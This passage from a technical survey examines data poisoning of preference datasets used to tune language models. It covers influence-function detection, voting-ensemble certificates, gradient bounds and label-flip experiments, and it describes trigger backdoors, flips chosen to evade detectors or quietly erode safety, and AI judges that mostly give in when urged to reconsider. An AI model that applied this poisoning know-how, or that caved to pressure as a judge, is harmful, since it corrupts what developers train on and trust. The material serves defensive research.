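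For ten pairs, every estimate is close to exact. For 800, the estimate for adding them is twice the true figure, because H is computed from the clean data and omits the curvature the new pairs add. Each pair contributes about ¼ near a weight of zero, so together they add about 200 to the penalty's 160. The estimate for removing them is too low, because H now includes their curvature, which would disappear with them. The developer would therefore expect deletion to undo about half of the backdoor, when it would undo all of it.

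Flipping a label neither adds nor removes curvature, so the estimate's error is smaller here, about 12%. The estimate is too high because the weight passes through zero, where the curvature peaks, as it moves from 1.18 to −1.18. Flips can also move the weight more than the estimate predicts. If an attacker flips 5,000 of the 8,000 opposing labels on the well-covered feature, the estimate is 1.20 but the true weight is 1.38, because the log-loss flattens as the gaps grow.

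A Newton step corrects most of this error by recomputing H for the changed dataset at the original parameters. It gives 1.11 for adding the 800 pairs and 1.18, the exact value, for removing them. But it needs a separate matrix inversion for each group of examples, whereas ordinary influence estimates need only one in total, because a group's estimate is the sum of its examples' estimates.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same errors in real data. On each of five datasets, they trained logistic regression and estimated the effect of removing each of 1,700 groups, which ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the examples. They chose most groups to be coherent, to make the estimates as bad as possible. The estimates were mostly too small, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations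 between 0.89 and 0.99. They also note that the estimates tend to be too large when examples are added instead of removed.

There is no general proof that the ranking will be good, and Koh and colleagues constructed data on which the estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. But the ranking was good in a case close to the prolific annotator problem. On MultiNLI, a language dataset with 392,702 examples, they estimated the effect of removing everything one crowdworker had written, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of actual retraining. The number of examples a worker had contributed did not predict that worker's influence. A developer could use such a ranking to decide whose labels to check first.

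### Examples that hide one another

Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a correction that takes less computation than a full Newton step. They divide each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature along its own direction that the example supplies. The estimate for a group is still the sum of the estimates for its members. They tested the correction by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on fixed embeddings of images, text and audio. The rescaled estimates stayed close to the results of retraining, while ordinary ones were typically too small and, on a dataset of cats and dogs, ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

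The correction matters most when a model has about as many features as examples. Leverages sum to at most the number of features, so with 4,096 features and 160,000 comparisons they average no more than 2.6%. The correction also doesn't fix the estimate for a coordinated attack. Each of the 800 trigger pairs has a leverage of only 0.0006, because the other 799 supply curvature in the same direction, so the rescaled estimate for removing all of them is still 0.62.

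Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, address overlap by adding a term for each pair of examples in a group that measures whether the two push the predicted quantity in similar directions. Across six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks, the resulting estimate tracked retraining substantially better than the plain sum. However, the added term comes from the curvature of the predicted quantity, and the method still uses the ordinary estimate of how far the parameters move. A reward gap in a linear model has no curvature, so the added term is zero and every error in the table remains.

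Finding the most damaging group of examples is harder than estimating the effect of a given group. One outlier can hide another, which statisticians call "masking", so that removing either alone changes little. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms that look for a group of under 1% of the data whose removal would reverse the sign of an estimated effect in linear regression. Methods that add up individual effects missed such groups even in regressions with a single explanatory variable. Only a greedy search, which repeatedly removes the most influential example and refits the model, passed every test. On a large language model, this search would require another training run for each refit.

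### Two votes that decide a leaderboard

Influence estimates work well when the model is small enough to refit, because the developer can check the answer. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, ranks the models with Bradley–Terry scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to drop to change the leader. Their method has four steps:

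1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take two closely ranked models and estimate each vote's influence on the difference between their scores.
3. Select the votes that do most to keep the higher-ranked model ahead.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and see whether the order has changed.

| Source of votes | Judge | Votes dropped to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
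| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one leading version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. When the researchers instead dropped 1% of the votes at random (about 575), the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. MT-bench's rankings were much more robust, perhaps because it uses expert judges and questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones.

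Flipping a vote changes the slope of the log-loss by 1, while dropping it changes the slope by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. The two changes are nearly equal for a very surprising vote, such as a win for the 43rd-ranked model over a leader, but for an even match a flip changes the slope twice as much. Someone who could flip votes would therefore probably need to flip no more votes than the table shows.

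The result is less alarming for preference tuning than it sounds, because the top two models were almost tied, and reversing a near-tie hardly affects a tuned model that samples its answers. When the researchers removed every match involving the second-placed model, it took 38 votes to change the leader.

The final refit makes every positive finding certain. In all nine datasets the researchers checked, including two from sport, the votes their method selected did change the leader. But masking can cause the method to miss a damaging set of votes, so not finding one doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

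### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, the change in the gradient from flipping a label depends on the current parameters, so a flip also changes the second derivatives of the loss. For a model with billions of parameters, the Hessian H is too large to compute or invert exactly, and it may not have an inverse because training rarely ends at a true minimum. Practitioners approximate H, add a constant to its diagonal, and often consider only a small set of added parameters.

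*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, a 2020 study by Basu, Pope and Feizi, found that the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on a network's depth, width and regularization. In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued that for neural networks the formula comes closer to estimating how the trained model would change if it lost an example while being kept near its current parameters and predictions than to estimating the result of retraining without that example. A defender needs the retraining result, because a planted label affects the model from the start of training.

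Recent work on language models gives more reason to trust the rankings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to select training sentences that might teach a model a grammatical rule without showing it directly, then retrained the models without them. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, for all 15 grammatical phenomena and in each of five models. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences had been selected for another.

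A person reading the top-ranked examples may not see why they matter, though. *Under the Influence* (2026) examined the ten highest-ranked training sentences for factual questions. About 66% mentioned only one of the things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned them together. If preference data behave similarly, a reviewer who reads the highest-scoring comparisons one by one could dismiss some that do damage. These two papers also test which examples rank highest, so they leave open whether the estimated size of an effect is right, and a limit on damage depends on that size.

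### Finding biased preference labels

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test on preference data. They drew 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped some labels to imitate a biased judge, who favored longer answers in one experiment and sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user, in the other. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each set. Then they scored every training comparison by its estimated effect on the loss over a small validation set without the bias, such as 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

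They compared this with four simpler scores. Two measured how far a comparison lay from the validation data in the network's internal representation, and two used the reward model's own uncertainty. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the probability that a flipped label scores higher than an unflipped one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Average precision is the share of flagged labels that are flipped, averaged over possible thresholds.

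| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| AUC, influence function | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| AUC, best simpler score | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Average precision, influence function | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Average precision, random ranking | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Unflipped labels flagged when catching 80% of flipped ones | 34% | 51% |

Influence functions also detected more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false alarm rate, although current models might do better than those two.

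An AUC of 0.80 helps little when bad labels are rare, as the last row shows. The threshold that catches 80% of the length-biased flips flags about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons, and only 14% of those are flipped. If the detector worked equally well in the reference setting, it would flag about 54,000 comparisons to catch 640 of 800 planted labels, and only 1.2% of the flagged comparisons would be planted. With ten planted labels, it would flag almost as many comparisons to catch eight.

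The top of the ranking is more useful. When Min and colleagues scored the original HH-RLHF labels, without flipping any, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. Influence functions are therefore a sensible way to choose which labels to recheck on a limited budget.

Min and colleagues also flipped the highest-scoring labels in the length-biased data and retrained the model. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer rose from 50% to 64%, compared with 59% for a model trained on the original labels. On pairs with a longer preferred answer, it fell from 45% to 38%, compared with 42% for the model trained on the original labels. The procedure seems to have pushed the model towards the preferences in the validation set instead of restoring the original labels. The retraining results deserve little weight, though, because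 the model trained on the original labels got only 49% of held-out pairs right across the two sets combined, no better than guessing.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed suspect labels instead of flipping them. They used about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and a model with one billion parameters. Dropping the 10% of examples with the worst scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They also replaced H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. This simpler score was worse at finding harmful examples but better at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of examples it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left accuracy at roughly 56%.

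### An attacker who plans around the detector

All of these detectors look for errors that were not designed to evade them. Min and colleagues' method needs a validation set that represents the failure, which a developer who does not know the trigger will not have. As few as 50 examples were enough when they matched the training data, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the validation set came from a different source.

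In the trigger example, the method fails completely if no validation prompt contains the trigger string. The validation loss then does not depend on the trigger weight. The injected pairs affect only that weight, so each has an estimated influence of exactly zero. Honest comparisons do affect the validation loss and get positive and negative scores, so the injected pairs fall in the middle of the ranking.

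A developer could instead look for comparisons whose removal would sharply raise the model's loss on those same comparisons, since nothing else in the data supports them. This needs no validation set, but it makes larger attacks harder to detect because the corrupted pairs mask one another. For a lone trigger pair, the estimated rise is 0.0016. An attack with 800 such pairs does far more damage, but the estimated rise for each pair is only 0.0002, because the other 799 still teach the model the same thing.

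Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their correction against a simple attack that added one mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data. Ordinary influence functions underestimated how much removing the copy would change the model's prediction for that image, and the rescaled version was much closer. But they do not expect the rescaled version to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

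Methods that rank labels can also help an attacker choose which ones to corrupt. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored preference pairs using safety-related features inside a reward model rather than influence functions. Flipping a small number of the pairs that most strongly favored safe answers substantially lowered the retrained model's safety score but barely changed its score on ordinary chat.

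Yang and colleagues' defence discards the pairs that could shift the gradient most if their labels were flipped. Unlike influence scores, it has a proven bound. It is also harder to evade by flipping labels, because the size of the possible shift doesn't depend on which label the dataset records. But an attacker who writes new pairs also controls their features, and can keep each possible shift small enough to avoid removal.

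## Certificates from models trained on separate parts of the data

A developer can also limit an attacker's reach by preventing any one record from influencing the whole system. Levine and Feizi (2020) do this in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and letting the models vote. A corrupted record lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker complete control of the affected model's vote, so the guarantee holds for any network, regardless of curvature, step sizes or the number of parameters.

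### Counting the votes

Each corrupted model can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. A winner that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes therefore still wins with k corrupted records.

Suppose 20 models choose between two answers and split 15 to 5. Four corrupted records can flip at most four votes, so the winner still leads by at least 11 to 9. A fifth can produce a tie. To be sure of surviving nine corrupted records, the winner needs a lead of at least 19, which with 20 models means a unanimous vote. Ten corrupted records can tie even a unanimous vote, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

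The developer counts votes from models trained on the collected data, which may already contain planted records. The certificate still applies because it covers every dataset within k changes of the collected one. If at most k of the collected records are corrupt, the clean data is one of those datasets and would have produced the same winner.

The developer also doesn't need to know an attacker's trigger. When a prompt contains the trigger, the models vote on that prompt, and the winning answer's lead in votes certifies that answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires a trigger that does not already work on models trained without poisoned data.

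Each record must be assigned to a part based only on its own contents, since otherwise adding one record could move others to different parts. Training must also produce the same model every time from the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. In their general method, a flipped label counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered record may be assigned to a different part. Their version for label flips avoids this by ignoring the label when assigning records. For preference data, a developer could assign each comparison using only its texts, with the two answers in a fixed order.

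The guarantee depends only on how many parts contain corrupted comparisons. If 160,000 comparisons are split into 20 parts of 8,000, an attacker who corrupts all 72,000 comparisons in nine parts controls only nine votes. A developer could therefore limit a dishonest annotator's influence by putting all of each person's labels in the same part. An annotator with 6,400 dishonest labels would then control one vote, whereas under group privacy the guarantee weakens exponentially with each label they contribute. Grouping labels by person would fail against someone who works under many names.

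### From one choice to a whole answer

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt the method to language models, which is harder for two reasons. First, a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so it no longer holds if the attacker can change the third. Second, there are so many possible answers that if the models voted on complete ones, nearly every model might propose a different answer, and none would have a useful lead.

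Ghitu and Wicker's main solution is to have the models vote on each token. Each model predicts the next token from the text so far, the token with the most votes is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes at each of the first L positions, then k corrupted records cannot change any of the first L tokens.

They call this guarantee "stability". Unlike uniform stability, it applies to one particular answer, and it means that the opening of that answer does not change at all. Their second guarantee, "validity", means that a specified harmful text does not appear. Validity allows harmless rewording, so it can hold where stability fails.

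The validity certificate is based on the number of models an attacker would have to control to make a particular harmful token win. The attacker does best by repeatedly moving a vote from the leading token to the harmful one. The table shows this number for several splits of 20 votes, counting a tie as a success for the attacker.

| Split of the 20 votes | Votes for the harmful token | Corrupted records that cannot change the winner | Corrupted records that cannot make the harmful token win |
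|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 15, 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 12, 5, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 9, 7, 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, one corrupted record may be enough to change the winner, but an attacker must corrupt six to force a token that no model proposed.

The certificate covers only the exact text the developer specifies, so a proof that the models will not produce one set of dangerous instructions does not rule out the same instructions in different words.

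### The test on preference data

Ghitu and Wicker tested both guarantees by tuning three open models, of about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, with DPO on HH-RLHF. They split the data into 20 parts and set τ = 0.1. The first table gives the share of prompts for which the answer's first token provably cannot change, and the average number of opening tokens with the same guarantee. In the run-off version, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

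| Model | Voting | First token fixed, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Tokens fixed, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
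| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The first token matters because many attacks on finished models replace the opening of a refusal with the opening of a compliant answer. But at k = 9, even run-off voting guarantees only about one token on average. Plain voting at k = 9 requires the 20 models to be unanimous, or nearly unanimous if the tie rule favors the winner. Gemma's models met that standard on about one prompt in ten.

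The harmful texts in the validity test came from HH-RLHF itself. Ghitu and Wicker describe each pair as one harmless answer and one helpful but potentially unsafe answer. Chehbouni and colleagues' audit found that many of the supposedly harmless answers were harmful too, so these texts only roughly represent what a developer would want to exclude. The last three columns of the next table give the average length over which the models provably cannot continue the harmful text, even after receiving its beginning.

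| Model | Certified for | Harmful first token excluded, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Tokens excluded, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Each prompt | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| OLMo-1B | Batch of 100 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 26.1 | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | Each prompt | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | Batch of 100 | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.5 |
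| Qwen1.5-4B | Each prompt | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Batch of 100 | 100% | 100% | 92.6% | 26.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |

The batch figures are the share of the 100 prompts that would survive the most damaging choice of nine corrupted parts, assuming the attacker has to use the same nine against every prompt. Ghitu and Wicker's headline result, more than 90% validity at k = 9, relies on this assumption. But an attacker targeting a single prompt can pick the nine parts that matter most for it, so the relevant figures are the 26% to 55% in the per-prompt rows.

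Nine comparisons are only 0.0056% of the 160,000 in the data. In the reference setting, this ensemble gives a good guarantee for one corrupted comparison, falls one short of covering ten, and gives none for 800. The guarantee covers only the preference data. Someone who corrupted the shared pretrained model could control all 20 votes.

The models can agree closely without having learned the preferences well. Each part's model trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model trained on all the data. Models that have barely moved from a common starting point will tend to agree. When Ghitu and Wicker had the models vote on five-token phrases instead, some later phrases were more secure than earlier ones. They found that the answers had collapsed into stock refusals, and they say the small amount of data in each part amplifies this effect. They don't report how good the ensemble's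 answers were.

### An attack far outside the certified budget

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the same 20-part ensembles against a real backdoor attack from the benchmark PoisonBench. The attack altered the preferred answers in about 10% of the comparisons so that a fixed trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the model mentioned the subject in triggered answers than a cleanly trained model did.

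The ensemble was harder to attack than a single model in all 24 tested combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, for OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject. The ensemble reduced this to 5.7%, the highest rate for any ensemble.

The certificate does not explain this result. Ten percent of the 160,000 comparisons is 16,000, about 1,800 times the largest budget that 20 voters can certify. If the corrupted comparisons were spread evenly, each part would contain about 800 of them, and all 20 models would have trained on poisoned data.

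Voting can still suppress a backdoor that works only some of the time. If each of 20 models independently chose a planted word with probability 0.3, more than half would choose it less than 2% of the time. Each model also had only 250 steps to learn the backdoor. A single model trained for 250 steps on one part would help separate the effect of voting from that of short training, but the comparison doesn't include one. Voting would not stop an attack that made every model respond reliably to the trigger.

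### More parts, and less data for each

Covering more corrupted records takes more voters, and each voter then learns from fewer comparisons. The table shows the trade-off for 160,000 comparisons.

| Corrupted comparisons, k | Parts needed if the vote is unanimous | Comparisons per part | Parts needed if the vote splits 75% to 25% | Comparisons per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 53,333 | 6 | 26,667 |
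| 10 | 21 | 7,619 | 42 | 3,810 |
| 800 | 1,601 | 100 | 3,202 | 50 |

Protecting against ten corrupted comparisons looks manageable, since splitting the data into 42 parts would leave each model with nearly 4,000 comparisons. Protecting against 800 would require so many parts that each model would have to learn the right preferences from 100 comparisons or fewer.

Ghitu and Wicker show that parts this small can work on a narrower task. They divided 50,000 examples of an assistant calling one of 150 software tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test prompt, the certified limit was 249 corrupted examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is close to the maximum possible with a vote among 500 models. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

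Half a percent is the same fraction as 800 comparisons in the reference setting, but there is reason to doubt that preference tuning would give the same result. Choosing among 150 tools is close to ordinary classification, and each training example shows the correct choice, whereas a preference label gives only one bit about two long answers. The certificate also covers wrong choices, so a tool call can be certified against poisoning and still be incorrect.

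This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least m clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no method can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/m corrupted examples in a dataset of n. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting with the most data-efficient learner available is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Better protection would have to come mainly from models that need fewer comparisons.

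Each model can also learn from more data if attackers can only flip labels. The texts are then trustworthy, so every model can train on all of them while seeing only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi used this approach on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For at least half the test images, they could certify predictions against more than 300 flipped labels, compared with nine added or removed images without it. The guarantee from a similar approach to preference tuning would not cover injected pairs.

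The other drawback is computing time. Training need not take longer, because each model is trained only on its own part of the data, but every model has to run whenever the system answers. On a single graphics processor, the 500 tool-calling models took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all in parallel would restore the original speed but would need far more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker tuned only the last three layers, answers came about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certified limit to 163. In token-by-token generation, the models also have to wait for one another at every token. Voting on five-token phrases cuts the work of checking for harmful text to about a fifth.

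### Bounding every parameter training could reach

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model. Their method follows ordinary training and keeps, for every parameter, an interval that contains all the values it could have reached under any allowed attack. Each step works as follows:

1. For every example in the batch, bound the gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals.
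2. Find how far the attacker could shift the batch's average gradient by corrupting the n worst examples.
3. Widen the intervals to include every resulting update.

After training, the developer checks whether every parameter setting inside the intervals gives the same answer to a prompt. If so, no allowed attack could have changed that answer. Unlike the bounds from stability theory, this calculation needs no curvature constant that holds everywhere. If an attacker can add arbitrary records, the method also requires gradient clipping, because those records could produce arbitrarily large gradients.

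The budget n applies to each batch rather than the whole dataset, so n = 1 allows one corrupted example at every step. This gives stronger protection than a total budget of one, but it widens the intervals. Step 2 widens them further because it picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, which no real attack could do. The intervals grow with every update and tend to widen exponentially with network depth. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee.

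In their successor paper, *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compared the method with voting on handwritten digits. Their bounds took a few seconds to compute, while training 3,000 voting models took about 20 hours, but voting gave the stronger guarantee in every case. Sosnin and colleagues also replaced the intervals with an exact optimization for a model with ten parameters, 128 training examples and one flipped label. This made the bounds 22 times tighter but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

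Neither paper applies the method to preference tuning. The closest experiment fine-tuned the last layer of a small network to recognize eye disease. About 600 wrong labels in each batch of 6,000 were enough to lower the certified accuracy to that of the network before fine-tuning. A reward model with a frozen network and a trainable last layer would be a natural next step. Extending the method to a full language model looks much harder, because the network is deep and the intervals are especially loose for losses with many classes, and a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands.

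### Attackers who adapt during training

All these methods start from a fixed dataset. Developers who keep collecting feedback while they update a model may face an attacker who watches the model change and adjusts each new record accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage such an attacker can do. The paper assumes that the attacker controls each incoming record with probability α and sees the current parameters θ before choosing it.

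The proof uses an arbitrary function h(θ). Once the process has settled, the average change in h from one step to the next is zero, so adding that change to the attacker's objective does not alter its long-run average. The average therefore cannot exceed the largest value of

objective(θ) + (expected value of h after the next update) − h(θ)

over all parameter settings and all records the attacker may submit. Any choice of h gives a valid bound. Bose and colleagues search for a good quadratic one, which they can do efficiently for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

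Bose and colleagues also tested the method on a linear reward model that used 30 features from BERT, an older language model. The reward model was trained on ratings of single answers for helpfulness and correctness rather than on comparisons. The certificate depended strongly on the learning rate and the size of the penalty, so a developer could use it to choose safer settings. The same mathematics should cover comparisons, because the learner uses each record only as a label multiplied by a feature vector, and that vector could be the difference between two answers' features. They leave deep networks to future work.

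Two features of the setup limit the bound's use for preference tuning. The bound covers average loss over a chosen set of prompts, so it protects a rare triggered prompt only if the prompt has substantial weight in that set. It also assumes that honest records always come from the same distribution. In ongoing preference collection, judges often compare answers written by the current model, so a planted label can change which answers honest judges see later. Neither this bound nor a vote certificate that counts only the planted labels covers that indirect effect.

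## Experiments with flipped labels and no trigger

Most of the bounds and certificates rule out almost nothing when 800 comparisons are corrupted. Researchers have also corrupted real preference datasets, trained models on them and measured what changed. The experiments in this section use no trigger, so the damage appears on ordinary prompts.

### Random flips

Wu randomly swapped up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on the altered data. The table shows how the DeBERTa models did on 8,552 held-out comparisons.

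| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Accuracy counts how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, and random flips mostly preserve that order. If judges prefer one answer with probability P and each label flips with probability f, the recorded share of preferences for that answer is P(1 − f) + (1 − P)f. This share stays above one half whenever P is above one half and f is below it. But the reward gap that fits the recorded share is smaller than the gap that fits P. A gap of 2 shrinks to 1.4 when f is 10% and to 0.63 when f is 30%. At 0.5%, the rate for 800 flips in the reference setting, it shrinks only to 1.96.

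Wu tracked this shrinkage through the average gap between preferred and rejected answers. On a fitted curve, the gap halves at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Under the formula, very small gaps halve at 25% and larger ones at lower rates (about 20% for a gap of 2), so DeBERTa's figure is plausible and Gemma's looks too high. Larger models may tolerate more noise, as Wu suggests, but the Gemma curve was fitted to only five corruption rates with three training runs at each, so some of the difference could come from the fit.

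Smaller gaps alone would do little harm. The tuned policy depends on the reward divided by τ, so a developer could largely compensate by lowering τ. Changes in the order of answers are harder to undo. At 10% corruption, the model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two clean training runs would presumably disagree on some pairs too, so corruption may not explain all of these changes.

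The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information about quality, but the model's ranking still had a correlation of 0.39 with length.

To measure the effect on the answers a user would see, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a clean reward model then scored that answer. This procedure, called best-of-N selection, depends only on the order of the scores, so smaller gaps between them can't affect it if the order stays the same. With clean labels, selection raised the score by 0.335, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that about 58% of judges would prefer the selected answer to a random one. The gain shrank as corruption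 increased and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose as it chose from more candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The test's measure of quality is limited because the clean reward model also learned from HH-RLHF and no person judged the selected answers.

Wu also tried flipping 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's disagreement with its clean version was 40% after the small-gap flips and 23% after the large-gap flips. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from pairs with small gaps.

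This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. Flipping a label changes the slope of the log-loss by 1, regardless of the reward gap. In a linear model, pairs with large gaps also tend to have large feature differences, so flipping them should do more harm, not less. An experiment by Shi and colleagues, described below, is consistent with the theory. Researchers should repeat Wu's comparison before developers use it to decide which labels to protect.

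### Wrong labels that nobody notices

If software or an attacker reverses a label after a judge has chosen, asking the judge to confirm the choice may not help. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers. In four of the comparisons, the next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four of theirs.

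The written explanations suggest that some participants partly remembered their original choice. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, although they didn't mention the swap. In another 21%, they praised features of the answer they had rejected. Professional labelling software often keeps both answers on screen, which should make swaps easier to spot, so the 91% figure may not apply to paid annotation.

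AI judges had a different weakness and were swayed more by urging than by false reports of their choices. When Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the opposite answer, nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases and the other six in 4% to 33%. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and then urged it to reconsider, the median rate of giving in was 91% across the thirteen models with usable results.

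The UltraFeedback dataset shows how wrong labels can get into a real training set. In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the dataset by rating and noticed poor answers at the top. The written critiques of these answers were highly negative, but their overall score was 10, the maximum. Argilla found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. The developers of Zephyr, an open language model, had already used the faulty scores for training.

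Argilla then derived new preferences from a different part of the dataset, the average of several ratings for separate qualities. This changed the preferred answer in about half of the cases. Wu attributes the change to correcting the bug, but it also reflects the switch to another kind of rating, so it overstates how many labels the bug made wrong. A model trained on the new preferences, which Argilla released in December 2023, beat Zephyr on two sets of benchmarks and matched it on a third. Changing about half of the labels made only a modest difference to average performance, and Argilla had found the error by browsing individual examples.

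### Flips chosen for a purpose

An attacker can get more from each flip by choosing labels that serve a goal. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the length attack that Kusaka and colleagues carried out with fewer flips. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more because commercial services often charge by length, without becoming noticeably less safe. They used LLaMA-7B and flipped 5% of the labels (roughly 16,500) in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, then trained a reward model and tuned the language model against it.

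They considered only pairs in which judges had preferred the shorter answer. They excluded the pairs whose reversal would most change how the reward model scores safety, then flipped the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. For comparison, they trained another model after flipping the same number of labels at random among the pairs with a shorter preferred answer.

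| | Clean labels | Random flips among suitable pairs | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts where the answer was longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Answers that an automatic classifier rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, while the reward model's accuracy on safety changed by at most a tenth of a point. As intended, the chosen flips affected length more and damaged safety less than the random flips did. When only 1% of the labels were flipped, the chosen flips did no better than the random ones. Even with the smaller flip sets described earlier, this kind of attack seems to need thousands of labels.

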